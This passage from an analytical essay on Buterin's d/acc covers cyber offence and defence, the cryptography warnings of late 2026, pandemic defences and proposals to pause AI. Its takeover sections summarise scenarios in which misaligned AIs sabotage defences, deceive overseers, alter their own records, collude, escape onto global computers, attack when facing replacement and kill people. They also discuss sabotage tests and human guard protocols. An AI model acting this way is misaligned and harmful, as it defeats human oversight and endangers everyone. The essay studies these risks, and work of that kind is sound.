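Glasswing was defensive but not decentralised, because Anthropic decided who could use the model. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but everyone else had to wait. Giving everyone access at once would have been fairer, but attackers would then have had the model while thousands of flaws were still unfixed. Central control seems justified for a tool this useful to both attackers and defenders, provided it ends soon. Defenders outside the first group also need the tool, and they include most of the organisations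 that can't afford good security.

### Whether attackers or defenders have gained more

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. A criminal who lets an AI agent act freely on a stranger's network loses little if it causes damage, but a hospital that does the same on its own network might shut down a ward.

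At that time software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using software designed to test a company's own defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked.

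The last detail is encouraging for defenders, because as long as attackers are using AI to exploit old flaws faster, ordinary patches and better passwords will stop many of them. If attackers were using it to discover flaws that nobody else knew about, an organisation could do everything right and still be breached. Some of the attackers depended on open models, which is a point in favour of restricting open weights.

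A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harm, because some criminals may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Record numbers of software repairs are ambiguous too. Programs may be getting safer, or programmers may be producing more flaws to repair as AI writes more of their code.

The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage over the many organisations that are slow to fix security flaws. This doesn't refute Buterin's view of the long run. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's earlier model, extra effort by both sides could help attackers first and defenders later. But nobody has measured how long the attackers' advantage will last, and a later advantage for defenders doesn't help a power company whose supply is cut off now. A better test would set an AI attacker against a network whose defenders also had AI, and would measure the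 damage rather than whether the attacker got in.

### The cryptography warnings of late 2026

Formal verification can't protect encryption or digital signatures if someone finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problems they rely on. Nobody knows how to do this now, but a proof that a program uses a cipher correctly assumes that those problems are hard. Many of the decentralised tools that Buterin favours depend on encryption and signatures. For example, whoever can produce the right signature for a digital wallet is in effect its owner.

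Nobody has yet built a large quantum computer, but one could solve the mathematical problems that most of today's digital signatures rely on. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore approved replacements that such a machine should not be able to break. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

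On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an internal Claude model had found. Sandle's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the papers describe a theoretical attack by a quantum computer on the mathematics behind both standards. The attack isn't practical against the versions in use. Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026) reports that a panel of outside experts agreed, but thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future.

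A separate warning followed on 2 December, when three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography already in use. The agencies didn't say which cryptography was affected, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency still told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Its first practical advice was to list everything that depends on cryptography and prepare to upgrade it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026) reports.

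Technology companies supported the move in a two-sentence statement. Reviery lists nine of them, including Apple, Google and OpenAI. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, counts eight and adds that British and Australian agencies also wanted a faster transition. The next day NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, but told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. Independent experts gave similar advice in The Straits Times' *'Don't panic': Cryptography experts urge action, not alarm, over AI warnings* (2026).

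Responses varied in urgency. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, brought forward its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should finish their highest-priority work by the start of 2031. Outsiders can't tell which timetable is more sensible, because they don't know what the companies found.

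People therefore have to move from old methods that may be weakening to new ones that AI has also begun to attack. As a precaution, they can use both at once, so that an attacker has to break both to read a message, or use longer keys, which make systems slower. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026), Buterin said in December that AI was unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, and that a severe shock would be a single disruption followed by stronger protection.

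He may be right about future messages, but an upgrade can't protect past ones. Anyone who recorded encrypted medical files in 2026 can keep them until a method of decrypting them appears. With wallets, the problem is that decentralisation makes upgrading slower. A bank can replace the cryptography for all its customers, and reverse a theft if it acts too late. The users of a blockchain have to agree on an upgrade, and then many of them may have to move their own funds, which the owner of a forgotten wallet won't do.

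The episode also provides some evidence for Buterin's side. A year earlier, Generous and colleagues had used codebreaking to show how AI could make research cheaper. A team of half a dozen experts might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. An enemy could run the same search just as cheaply. But in this case, as far as is publicly known, companies that wanted to fix the problem found it first and told the government.

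### Four defences against a pandemic

Protection against disease has a longer record, though few of the trials involve an engineered virus. Air filters pull a room's air through dense fibres that trap virus-carrying particles. In early 2021, doctors at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge tested machines that combined filters with ultraviolet lamps on a Covid ward. They detected the virus in the air on all five days before the machines ran, none of the five days while the machines were running, and four of the five days afterwards.

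Cleaner air doesn't always reduce infections by much. Among 169 primary schools studied in the US state of Georgia in late 2020, those that combined better ventilation with filters had 48% fewer Covid cases than those that did neither, though some of the difference may be because those schools were more careful in other ways. A later randomised trial tested filters in residents' bedrooms at three Australian care homes. Residents with working filters had fewer respiratory infections, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it. Residents also shared dining rooms and lounges, where the bedroom filters didn't clean the air.

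Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria. Traditional lamps can hurt people's eyes and skin, so engineers aim them across the top of a room and let air currents carry germs into the beam. During a measles epidemic in 1941, the American engineer William Wells found that about 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with lamps, compared with about 54% in classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere failed to repeat this result, probably because children also infected one another on school buses and at home.

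More recent evidence comes from a hospital in Lima, where researchers piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to cages of guinea pigs. When the lamps were off, 35% of the animals became infected, compared with 9.5% when they were on. A newer type of lamp, far-UVC, uses a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates the skin, so it can light the whole room. In a British test chamber in 2022, it removed 98% of the bacteria that researchers sprayed into the air, but the test did not include people breathing on each other at close range.

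Early detection relies on reading genetic sequences from patients, sewage or air. Sequencing everything in a sample can reveal a completely new virus, which the usual laboratory test, PCR, can't do because it copies a sequence that scientists already know. Researchers at the University of California in San Diego sequenced sewage and detected new Covid variants up to 14 days before doctors found them in patients, but they knew what kind of virus they were looking for. If one genetic fragment in ten million came from an unknown virus, a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to see about a hundred from that virus, and software would then have to recognise those as dangerous.

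Buterin also wants tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can stay at home. Slovakia tried a cruder version in autumn 2020, when it gave most adults a rapid Covid test and told those who tested positive to quarantine with their households. In places that ran two rounds of testing a week apart, the proportion testing positive fell by 58%. Other restrictions were in force at the same time, so the whole fall can't be attributed to testing.

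Vaccines have the strongest trial evidence. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of more than 40,000 people, 8 people who received the vaccine caught Covid, compared with 162 who received a placebo. Speed was a bigger problem than effectiveness. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of a similar vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but no Western regulator authorised a Covid vaccine until December. Even if AI shortened the design stage to minutes, it would save almost no time, because trials and manufacturing took nearly all of it.

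### Checking Buterin's arithmetic

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Measles, with an R0 usually estimated at 12 to 18, is among the most contagious diseases known. If a defence brings the average number of people each case infects below 1, each round of infection is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

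Buterin suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a general boost to immunity in the nose and lungs by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to bring even the most contagious measles down to about one new infection per case. He presents the figures as rough guesses and thinks better technology could exceed them.

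These figures hold only if everyone has the protection. If better air reaches only half of the places where people infect one another, transmission falls to ½ × ¼ + ½ = 0.625 of its original level, a reduction of 1.6 times instead of 4. By the same calculation, the reduction of 3 times becomes 1.5, and the reduction of 1.5 times becomes 1.2. Together, the three measures reduce transmission by only 2.9 times, and each person with measles still infects about six others. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage and adds a virus with an R0 of 3, roughly that of the original Covid.

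| Coverage of each measure | Combined reduction | People each case infects if R0 is 18 | People each case infects if R0 is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 times | 6.3 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 6.1 times | 3.0 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 18 times | 1.0 | 0.17 |

Measles would keep spreading through an unvaccinated population even at 90% coverage, but half coverage would nearly be enough to stop a virus like the original Covid. With an R0 of 3, a single case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, compared with one or two at 1.04. Slowing the spread that much would give vaccine makers a great deal of time.

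Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures work independently, and they probably don't. Rich cities might buy all three while poor ones buy none. If all three measures cover the same half of transmission and none covers the other half, the total falls only to ½ × 1/18 + ½, or 0.53 of its original level. Each case of measles would then infect between nine and ten people instead of six. Quarantine may also make filters less effective. People who stay at home when they are ill can't infect their colleagues, so a larger share of the remaining infections happens in kitchens and bedrooms, where there are fewer filters.

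Of the three factors, the fourfold reduction from better air has the best support, because Wells and the Lima researchers both found something close to it. But they measured it inside treated rooms, and people also spend time in untreated ones. If a third of infections happen at such close range that filters and lamps make no difference, better air achieves only a twofold reduction, and the full programme achieves a ninefold reduction instead of an 18-fold one. The threefold reduction from warnings depends on tests that don't yet exist and on people obeying the warnings. Evidence for the immune boost is weaker still. In a large international trial, health workers given the tuberculosis vaccine BCG, which some scientists hoped would strengthen immunity in general, caught Covid about as often as those who weren't.

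An attacker could also avoid these defences by using something that doesn't spread through the air like a normal virus. Buterin concedes that his argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life. Mirror-life organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, so human immune systems might fail to recognise them. He expects people to find defences against both threats but doesn't describe any.

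### Why one gap matters more in software

A company can send a software fix to a million customers for little more than the cost of sending it to one, and they can all install it the same day. Filtering the air in a million rooms costs roughly a million times as much as filtering it in one, and installing the equipment would take years. If an AI-assisted attack might come within two years, software is where new spending could still reach most people in time. Software's advantage is smaller for old industrial equipment, which engineers often have to replace machine by machine.

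The costs also fall on different people. A large software company can pass the cost of securing its product on to customers, but volunteers maintain many of the free programs it depends on. The owner of a building has to pay for clean air, even though it is largely a public good. Generous and colleagues observe that governments have long been reluctant to spend money on protection against threats that may never appear. Filters are easier to justify because they also prevent colds and flu. A detector for unknown viruses may find nothing for ten years, so a finance ministry looking for savings may cut its funding.

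Partial coverage is much more useful against disease than against hacking. Suppose each measure in Buterin's programme misses 5% of transmission. A virus with an R0 of 3 still dies out quickly, because each case infects about 0.2 others if the gaps fall in different places and about 0.3 if they all fall in the same places. Unlike a virus, a hacker searches for the gaps, and AI makes that search very easy. If 5% of a company's computers remain unpatched, the attacker needs only one of them, and may then be able to reach the rest. Sandboxes and separate networks are valuable because they limit what an attacker gains from a single success.

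There is less evidence about whether AI helps attackers or defenders in biology. In November 2025 Generous and colleagues saw early signs that AI could help small groups create dangerous pathogens, but thought it did not yet let them seriously threaten a society's survival. They warned that this might change as the technology improves. Attackers have the advantage Chismon described in software, which is that they can act without anyone's permission. A company with a new vaccine has to test it on thousands of volunteers and then build up production, while a terrorist with a new virus has to do neither. Cleaning the air reduces that advantage because it works before anyone has identified the virus.

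## If the danger is AI systems seizing control

Filters and software patches are useful against criminals because engineers know roughly what criminals can do and can test a defence against it. Many critics of d/acc accept this but think defence would fail against a superintelligent AI that tried to seize control for itself. Buterin argued otherwise in July 2025, and several people who study AI takeover answered him in detail.

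### The ending Buterin disputes

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, an American company called OpenBrain relies on its AI, Agent-4, for most of its research. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to American leaders and secretly makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. In 2029 the two AIs persuade their governments to replace both AIs with a single system, Consensus-1, supposedly to keep the peace. By mid-2030 robots run a vast economy of their own and people are in the way. Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with biological weapons that cause no symptoms at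 first, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare guessing the plans of such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They chose one concrete story because they learned more from working out the details than from asserting that a superintelligence would find some way to win. They think the story would still make sense if OpenBrain's AI were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

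### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He leaves aside the scenario's dates and whether superintelligence would be dangerous by default. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings by then. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but thinks clean air and early detection would make a quick and total victory for the AI unlikely.

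To protect more than a small community of enthusiasts, he says, these defences need three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not dominate the world's information so thoroughly that nobody wants to mount a defence.

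Buterin thinks physical security could end up either centralised or local. Some countries have a national police force and others have local ones. Governments that rebuild their forces for the AI era could all buy from the same company or choose local, open-source systems.

On hacking, he argues from the scenario's own assumptions. If a hundred million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he writes, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario implies. The argument holds only if some of those copies are on the defenders' side.

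To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and serve their interests. The Taiwanese app Message Checker already does a simple version of this by checking links and rumours on the user's phone. Few people would adopt such tools within three years, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

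Kokotajlo thinks the miracle cures are consistent with humans being helpless. In his scenario, by the time OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs invent the cures, they have bought up, merged with or crushed their competitors, so no independent second-strongest AI remains to install the filters. He and Buterin therefore disagree more about who will be able to build and install a filter than about what it can do. Who will be able to do so depends on whether any powerful AI is loyal to people, how far ahead the leading AI is, and how many of the others are independent of it.

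### Whether anyone has a loyal AI

Buterin's loyal assistants can't exist unless someone knows how to make an AI loyal, and in the race ending nobody does. Kokotajlo allows that some minor company might learn by 2028 to build a trustworthy AI of roughly human ability. He thinks it would come too late, and that OpenBrain's AI could hold it back with regulation and distractions. American leaders couldn't get a second opinion from DeepCent's AI, because it is also misaligned and they wouldn't trust a Chinese adviser.

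An AI trying to seize control could keep people undefended while appearing to help them. Kokotajlo imagines OpenBrain's AI loudly funding all sorts of d/acc projects except the few that could stop its takeover. For example, it might produce excellent vaccines while its detector for unknown viruses kept having technical problems. He compares this to OpenAI's behaviour. He argues that a company that cared a lot about preventing concentrated power would spend money on better ways of governing itself and lobby to make them compulsory for everyone. He thinks OpenAI can neglect most of this without alarming people, because they don't agree that it obviously should do it.

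In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests a way to catch such neglect. Staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop withholding ideas. Davidson doubts that OpenBrain would do this, and isn't sure how much it would help.

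One missing idea would be weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that their AI is a saboteur, and that a saboteur would leave out a given good idea 60% of the time, compared with 30% for an honest AI. One omission then raises their suspicion only to 18%, and a company two months ahead of its rival is unlikely to stop for that. Several omissions would be stronger evidence, but a careful saboteur would list nearly all the ideas and then carry out the decisive one badly, and checking the quality of the work is harder than comparing lists.

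Another commenter, the researcher Lukas Finnveden, thinks Davidson's plan could have a substantial effect if everyone at OpenBrain supported it. Kokotajlo concedes this, but he was imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI and worry about China instead. His scenario includes roughly the kind of warning Davidson wants, and the committee votes to carry on. The test's value therefore depends on people's willingness to act on an ambiguous result.

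Even without sabotage, people may fail to build defences. Yudkowsky asks why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions that chatbots encourage. Project Glasswing is a partial answer, since it gave selected defenders early access to a powerful tool for finding software bugs. But repairs lagged far behind discoveries, and software companies had a much stronger commercial reason to act than anyone has for protecting the public from a future superintelligence.

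### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI is six months behind would lose. The stronger AI might think of an attack they hadn't foreseen, or find a way to undermine their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months, so the safe AI would probably fall behind.

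Davidson replies that six months matters little if it takes years to build the physical infrastructure for either a defence or a takeover. How far this is true depends on how fast robots can build more robots. If both sides' stocks of robots and equipment double every d months, a side with a lead of L months has 2^(L/d) times as much as its rival.

| Lead | Stock doubles every 12 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
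|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |

In *AI 2027*, the robot economy of 2028 would double in about a year if it could not trade with humans. At that speed Davidson is right, because a defender six months behind would have about 70% of the attacker's equipment and could put up a serious fight. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the doubling time might eventually fall to weeks, since plants and insects can multiply that fast. If it did, a six-month lead would be decisive. The AI Futures Project also rejects the more general claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread.

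Ideas can improve much faster than factories. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs make a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal about 26 years of progress at the old pace. There is also some real-world evidence that short leads matter in hacking. OpenAI's July model never broke into the Zero Energy test network, but by December the company's two Astra models had succeeded in every run they completed, though no human defenders opposed them. Davidson's reply is therefore more convincing for filters and sensors than for software.

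Kokotajlo also argues that surviving the first attack would not mean winning the war. France, he says, might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. He admits that real events would probably be messier than the scenario's clean massacre, but he thinks the situation would be grim if a deceptive superintelligence already had the trust of its company and the American government.

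### Whether several AIs would check one another

Buterin wants capable AI spread among many owners so that no single system can dominate. Finnveden thinks this could fail if the systems are all misaligned and cooperate with each other. For example, the American armed forces might buy AI from several companies, which would prevent any one system from commanding everything, but the systems might together overthrow humanity and share what they won. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski adds that even thousands of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs could all end up with the same faults.

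Suppose each company has a 20% chance of building an AI that is loyal to people. If three companies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.2³, or 0.8%. More companies therefore make people much safer if one loyal AI can hold off the others, and much less safe if one disloyal AI is enough for a takeover. If Demski is right and the companies succeed or fail together, both probabilities stay close to 20% and the number of companies hardly matters.

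Davidson questions why misaligned AIs would side with one another rather than with people. Any of them could betray the rest for a reward. People can make promises through courts and contracts, which they have reason to uphold, whereas an AI that plans to break the law and deceive its owners gives other AIs a reason to doubt its word. Some AIs might also be satisfied with fairly little. Suppose three AIs plan to divide everything equally and think they have a 60% chance of winning. Each can expect a fifth of the total, so a guaranteed offer of more than that should tempt one to defect. If it thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their word, the offer must be more than two-fifths.

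Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objects that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI was keeping it, and that a superintelligence would betray them once they stopped being useful. Finnveden favours trying, but doubts that people would offer enough, even if a good offer would prevent a takeover. He also expects that people eventually couldn't judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson thinks some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its data centre.

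The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race, in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. One of them builds Elara-3, a loyal AI. After a leak about Agent-4, the government orders the two AIs to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. The experts can't be sure which AI is right. The president decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and shuts it down, but by then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy and allied itself with DeepCent's AI. DeepCent then decides to freeze its copies too, but Agent-4 escapes onto computers around the world before DeepCent has finished.

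The two misaligned AIs work out that they have only about a 10% chance of taking over, so they bargain. People keep the Earth and a quarter of space, and the AIs get the rest. The scenario's main author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues are, and a story can't show how likely these events are. But both sides' predictions partly come true in it. The misaligned AIs join forces, as Finnveden feared, and a loyal rival AI backed by America's computing power keeps them from winning.

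The other ending of *AI 2027* also includes a bargain, in which a loyal American superintelligence gives a weaker, misaligned Chinese one resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. So Kokotajlo's group accepts that one AI can restrain another. In both stories, the restraint depends on somebody having a powerful, loyal AI.

### When doubt about winning is enough

Buterin argues that defenders don't have to be sure of winning, because a high probability of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already has a powerful position from attacking. *Multipolar civilisation depends on maintaining an attacker's* argues more generally that power can stay divided as long as attacking is against each actor's own interest.

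Whether defences deter an AI depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. If full control is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attack 0 and peace s, it gains by attacking only when its chance of success is greater than s. An AI that advises every government and expects to go on doing so might put s at 0.8, in which case defences that cut its chance of success from 99% to 70% would deter it. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might put s at 0.05 and attack with a 10% chance of success. The Existential Risks Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on the danger that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance at all.

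A patient AI is also hard to deter for long. Consensus-1 waits until nobody could resist it, and people trust it more with every quiet week. Unless defences improved as fast as the AI's power grew, it would gradually lose the doubts about succeeding that had held it back. Even while it had those doubts, it might attack by mistake if it underestimated defences that people had kept secret, so defenders who want to deter it should let it know what they have.

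### Defending every area at once

Demski thinks showing that particular weapons might fail is beside the point, because a superintelligence would choose a better method than anyone discussing the risk can imagine. For example, it might attack a world full of air filters in a way that has nothing to do with air.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, takes a similar view of d/acc. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that defensive technology could limit the harm from terrorists and uncontrolled AI if it worked in all relevant domains. They call this "a very strong requirement" and don't expect anyone to meet it, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to stop. They think a defensive programme might avoid some risks, and that strict controls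 on the supply of dangerous materials would make it more workable. Those controls would need far more government involvement than d/acc's supporters usually want. Barnett and Scher would rather build the means to halt advanced AI development worldwide.

The law puts defenders at a disadvantage too. The Existential Risks Observatory points out that a loyal AI has to obey the law, while a hostile one can take over strangers' servers and spend stolen money. The loyal AI does have some legal advantages, such as open access to funds and police cooperation.

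How strong the requirement is depends on what the AI needs to win. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its electricity, because people still run the power stations. It would need both a working weapon and enough robots to keep its computers running. In the race ending, the AI waits until it has both. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a route that needs much less preparation. An escaped AI hacks household and warehouse robots, uses them to spread several biological weapons, and then slowly rebuilds industry with nobody left to interfere. Securing robots against hacking would block that route even if the air were full of viruses, but not if people had already given the AI a robot workforce.

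RAND's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* offers the more hopeful hypothesis that safeguards built on the limits of physics and mathematics, which even a superintelligence must obey, might "deny, delay, and expose" its attacks. A critical reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, notes that humans have already beaten some of the suggested safeguards. For example, the Stuxnet program reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet.

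The reply sees more merit in RAND's proposal that several people should have to agree before anyone can open a critical system. If an AI has a 50% chance of persuading each of five guards, and their decisions are independent, it persuades all five only 3% of the time. If it has a 90% chance with each, it succeeds 59% of the time, and if the guards all ask the same AI for advice, having five of them adds little protection. Many systems would also need guarding, including nuclear weapons, water supplies and self-driving cars. But hardening them would protect people from anyone's AI, including an open-weight model that a criminal had retrained.

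Once an AI had copied itself around the world, the remaining options for stopping it would be poor. According to Vermeer, who examined them for RAND, disrupting the internet would severely damage society and probably wouldn't stop the AI completely. Another AI designed to hunt it down might be more precise, but nobody knows whether it would work, and people could lose control of that one too.

### Deterrence and nonproliferation instead

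Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that AI often favours attackers, so they put less trust in defence and more in keeping dangerous systems from existing or spreading. They think a country that handed AI research entirely to AI and ran it at full speed would probably lose control. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Developers couldn't safely practise the later stages, since a single failure might be permanent.

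*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes a form of deterrence between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country racing to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the result. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. Knowing this, no country would try. The paper also proposes nonproliferation, which means tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and having AI companies screen out malicious users. It still supports the wide spread of technologies that favour defence, including air filters, which Buterin also supports.

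RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that the threat of sabotage is believable. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Barnett and Scher are less dismissive, but say that each country would have to detect the other's secret dash for superintelligence and respond before it succeeded. They add that sabotage meant to preserve the balance of power wouldn't prevent every accident, because both countries might rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and build a misaligned one.

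Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the AI race or restrict it. This is closer to Buterin's approach, although it relies on a national government and mainly addresses rival states' military uses of AI.

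Sabotage and hardening are both meant to counter an attack, or at least a project that looks like one. *Superintelligence Strategy* also describes a loss of control that involves neither. Companies hand decisions to AI because competitors that do so are faster, armies follow for the same reason, and eventually nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy. Hardening would not prevent this, and no single moment would trigger sabotage. Spreading AI among many owners might even speed it up, since a company that kept human managers would have more competitors ready to take its customers.

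## If there is little time: building defences and slowing AI

Buterin's programme of clean air, local vaccines and proven software would take years to carry out. In *d/acc*, he says that the best criticism of his 2023 essay came from people in AI safety, who doubted there was that much time. They argued that people could concentrate on building good things if superintelligence were half a century away, but that if it were only about six years away, governments would also have to slow down the dangerous things, even if that upset powerful people.

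In his first essay, Buterin offered little on what to do if time were short, beyond a general appeal not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. In January 2025 he wrote that if AI risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away, he would support legal liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a way to switch off most of the world's large-scale AI computing.

Buterin was wary of regulation in general. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, which suggested that a rule based on training costs would quickly go out of date. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to create a disastrous superintelligence, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

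### Liability

Under liability rules, people who suffer harm can sue those responsible. Buterin would start by making users of AI liable, because they decide what it does. If users had to pay for the damage, they would prefer tools that do what they ask over agents that might act on their own. But some users are poor or anonymous, so he would also hold deployers (companies that run a model for customers) and developers liable.

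His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Cloud companies and biology laboratories would then have a strong reason to secure their machines, and no official would have to choose which defences to fund. But the law would be punishing victims of a crime. A court could reduce the unfairness by excusing owners who had taken reasonable precautions.

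Liability is much weaker against the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Amodei argues that AI companies need regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

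### The soft pause

Buterin's stronger measure would let the world cut its available AI computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. A cut could also help people win a fast-moving fight against an AI already out of control.

In the version he describes in most detail, every industrial AI machine would contain a secure chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures each week. The signatures would come from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centres running while stopping another's. Home computers would be exempt.

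Buterin prefers the soft pause to export controls, which let a country restrict its rivals' computing while expanding its own. He concedes that both the soft pause and liability have holes. They would also only be stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

The scheme has other weaknesses. Any of the three bodies could stop the world's AI computing by refusing to sign. If each independently had a 2% chance per year of doing so for selfish reasons, there would be about a 6% chance per year that at least one did. Someone who stole all three signing keys could also keep the machines running through an emergency.

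Installing the chips would take time too. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, nobody retires old machines, and every machine added from now on has the secure chip, the new machines will make up half of the total after one year, 90% after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. A government that expects superintelligence in three years would therefore have to shut down older data centres by law, but Buterin distrusts legal shutdowns because they invite exemptions for armed forces.

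### How much time a cut would buy

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so they gradually undo a cut. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, and a cut leaves a share r of computing power, the remaining machines can match what all of them could do before the cut after

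t = ln(1/r) / ln(g) years.

With g = 6, a 90% cut offsets about 1.3 years of progress and a 99% cut about 2.6 years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Progress a 90% cut offsets | Progress a 99% cut offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra computing power improves a model, then attributed the rest of the progress in leading models to better algorithms. Depending on the family, the yearly gain could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold. When they looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold. They also lacked the data to test whether algorithms improve faster at larger scales.

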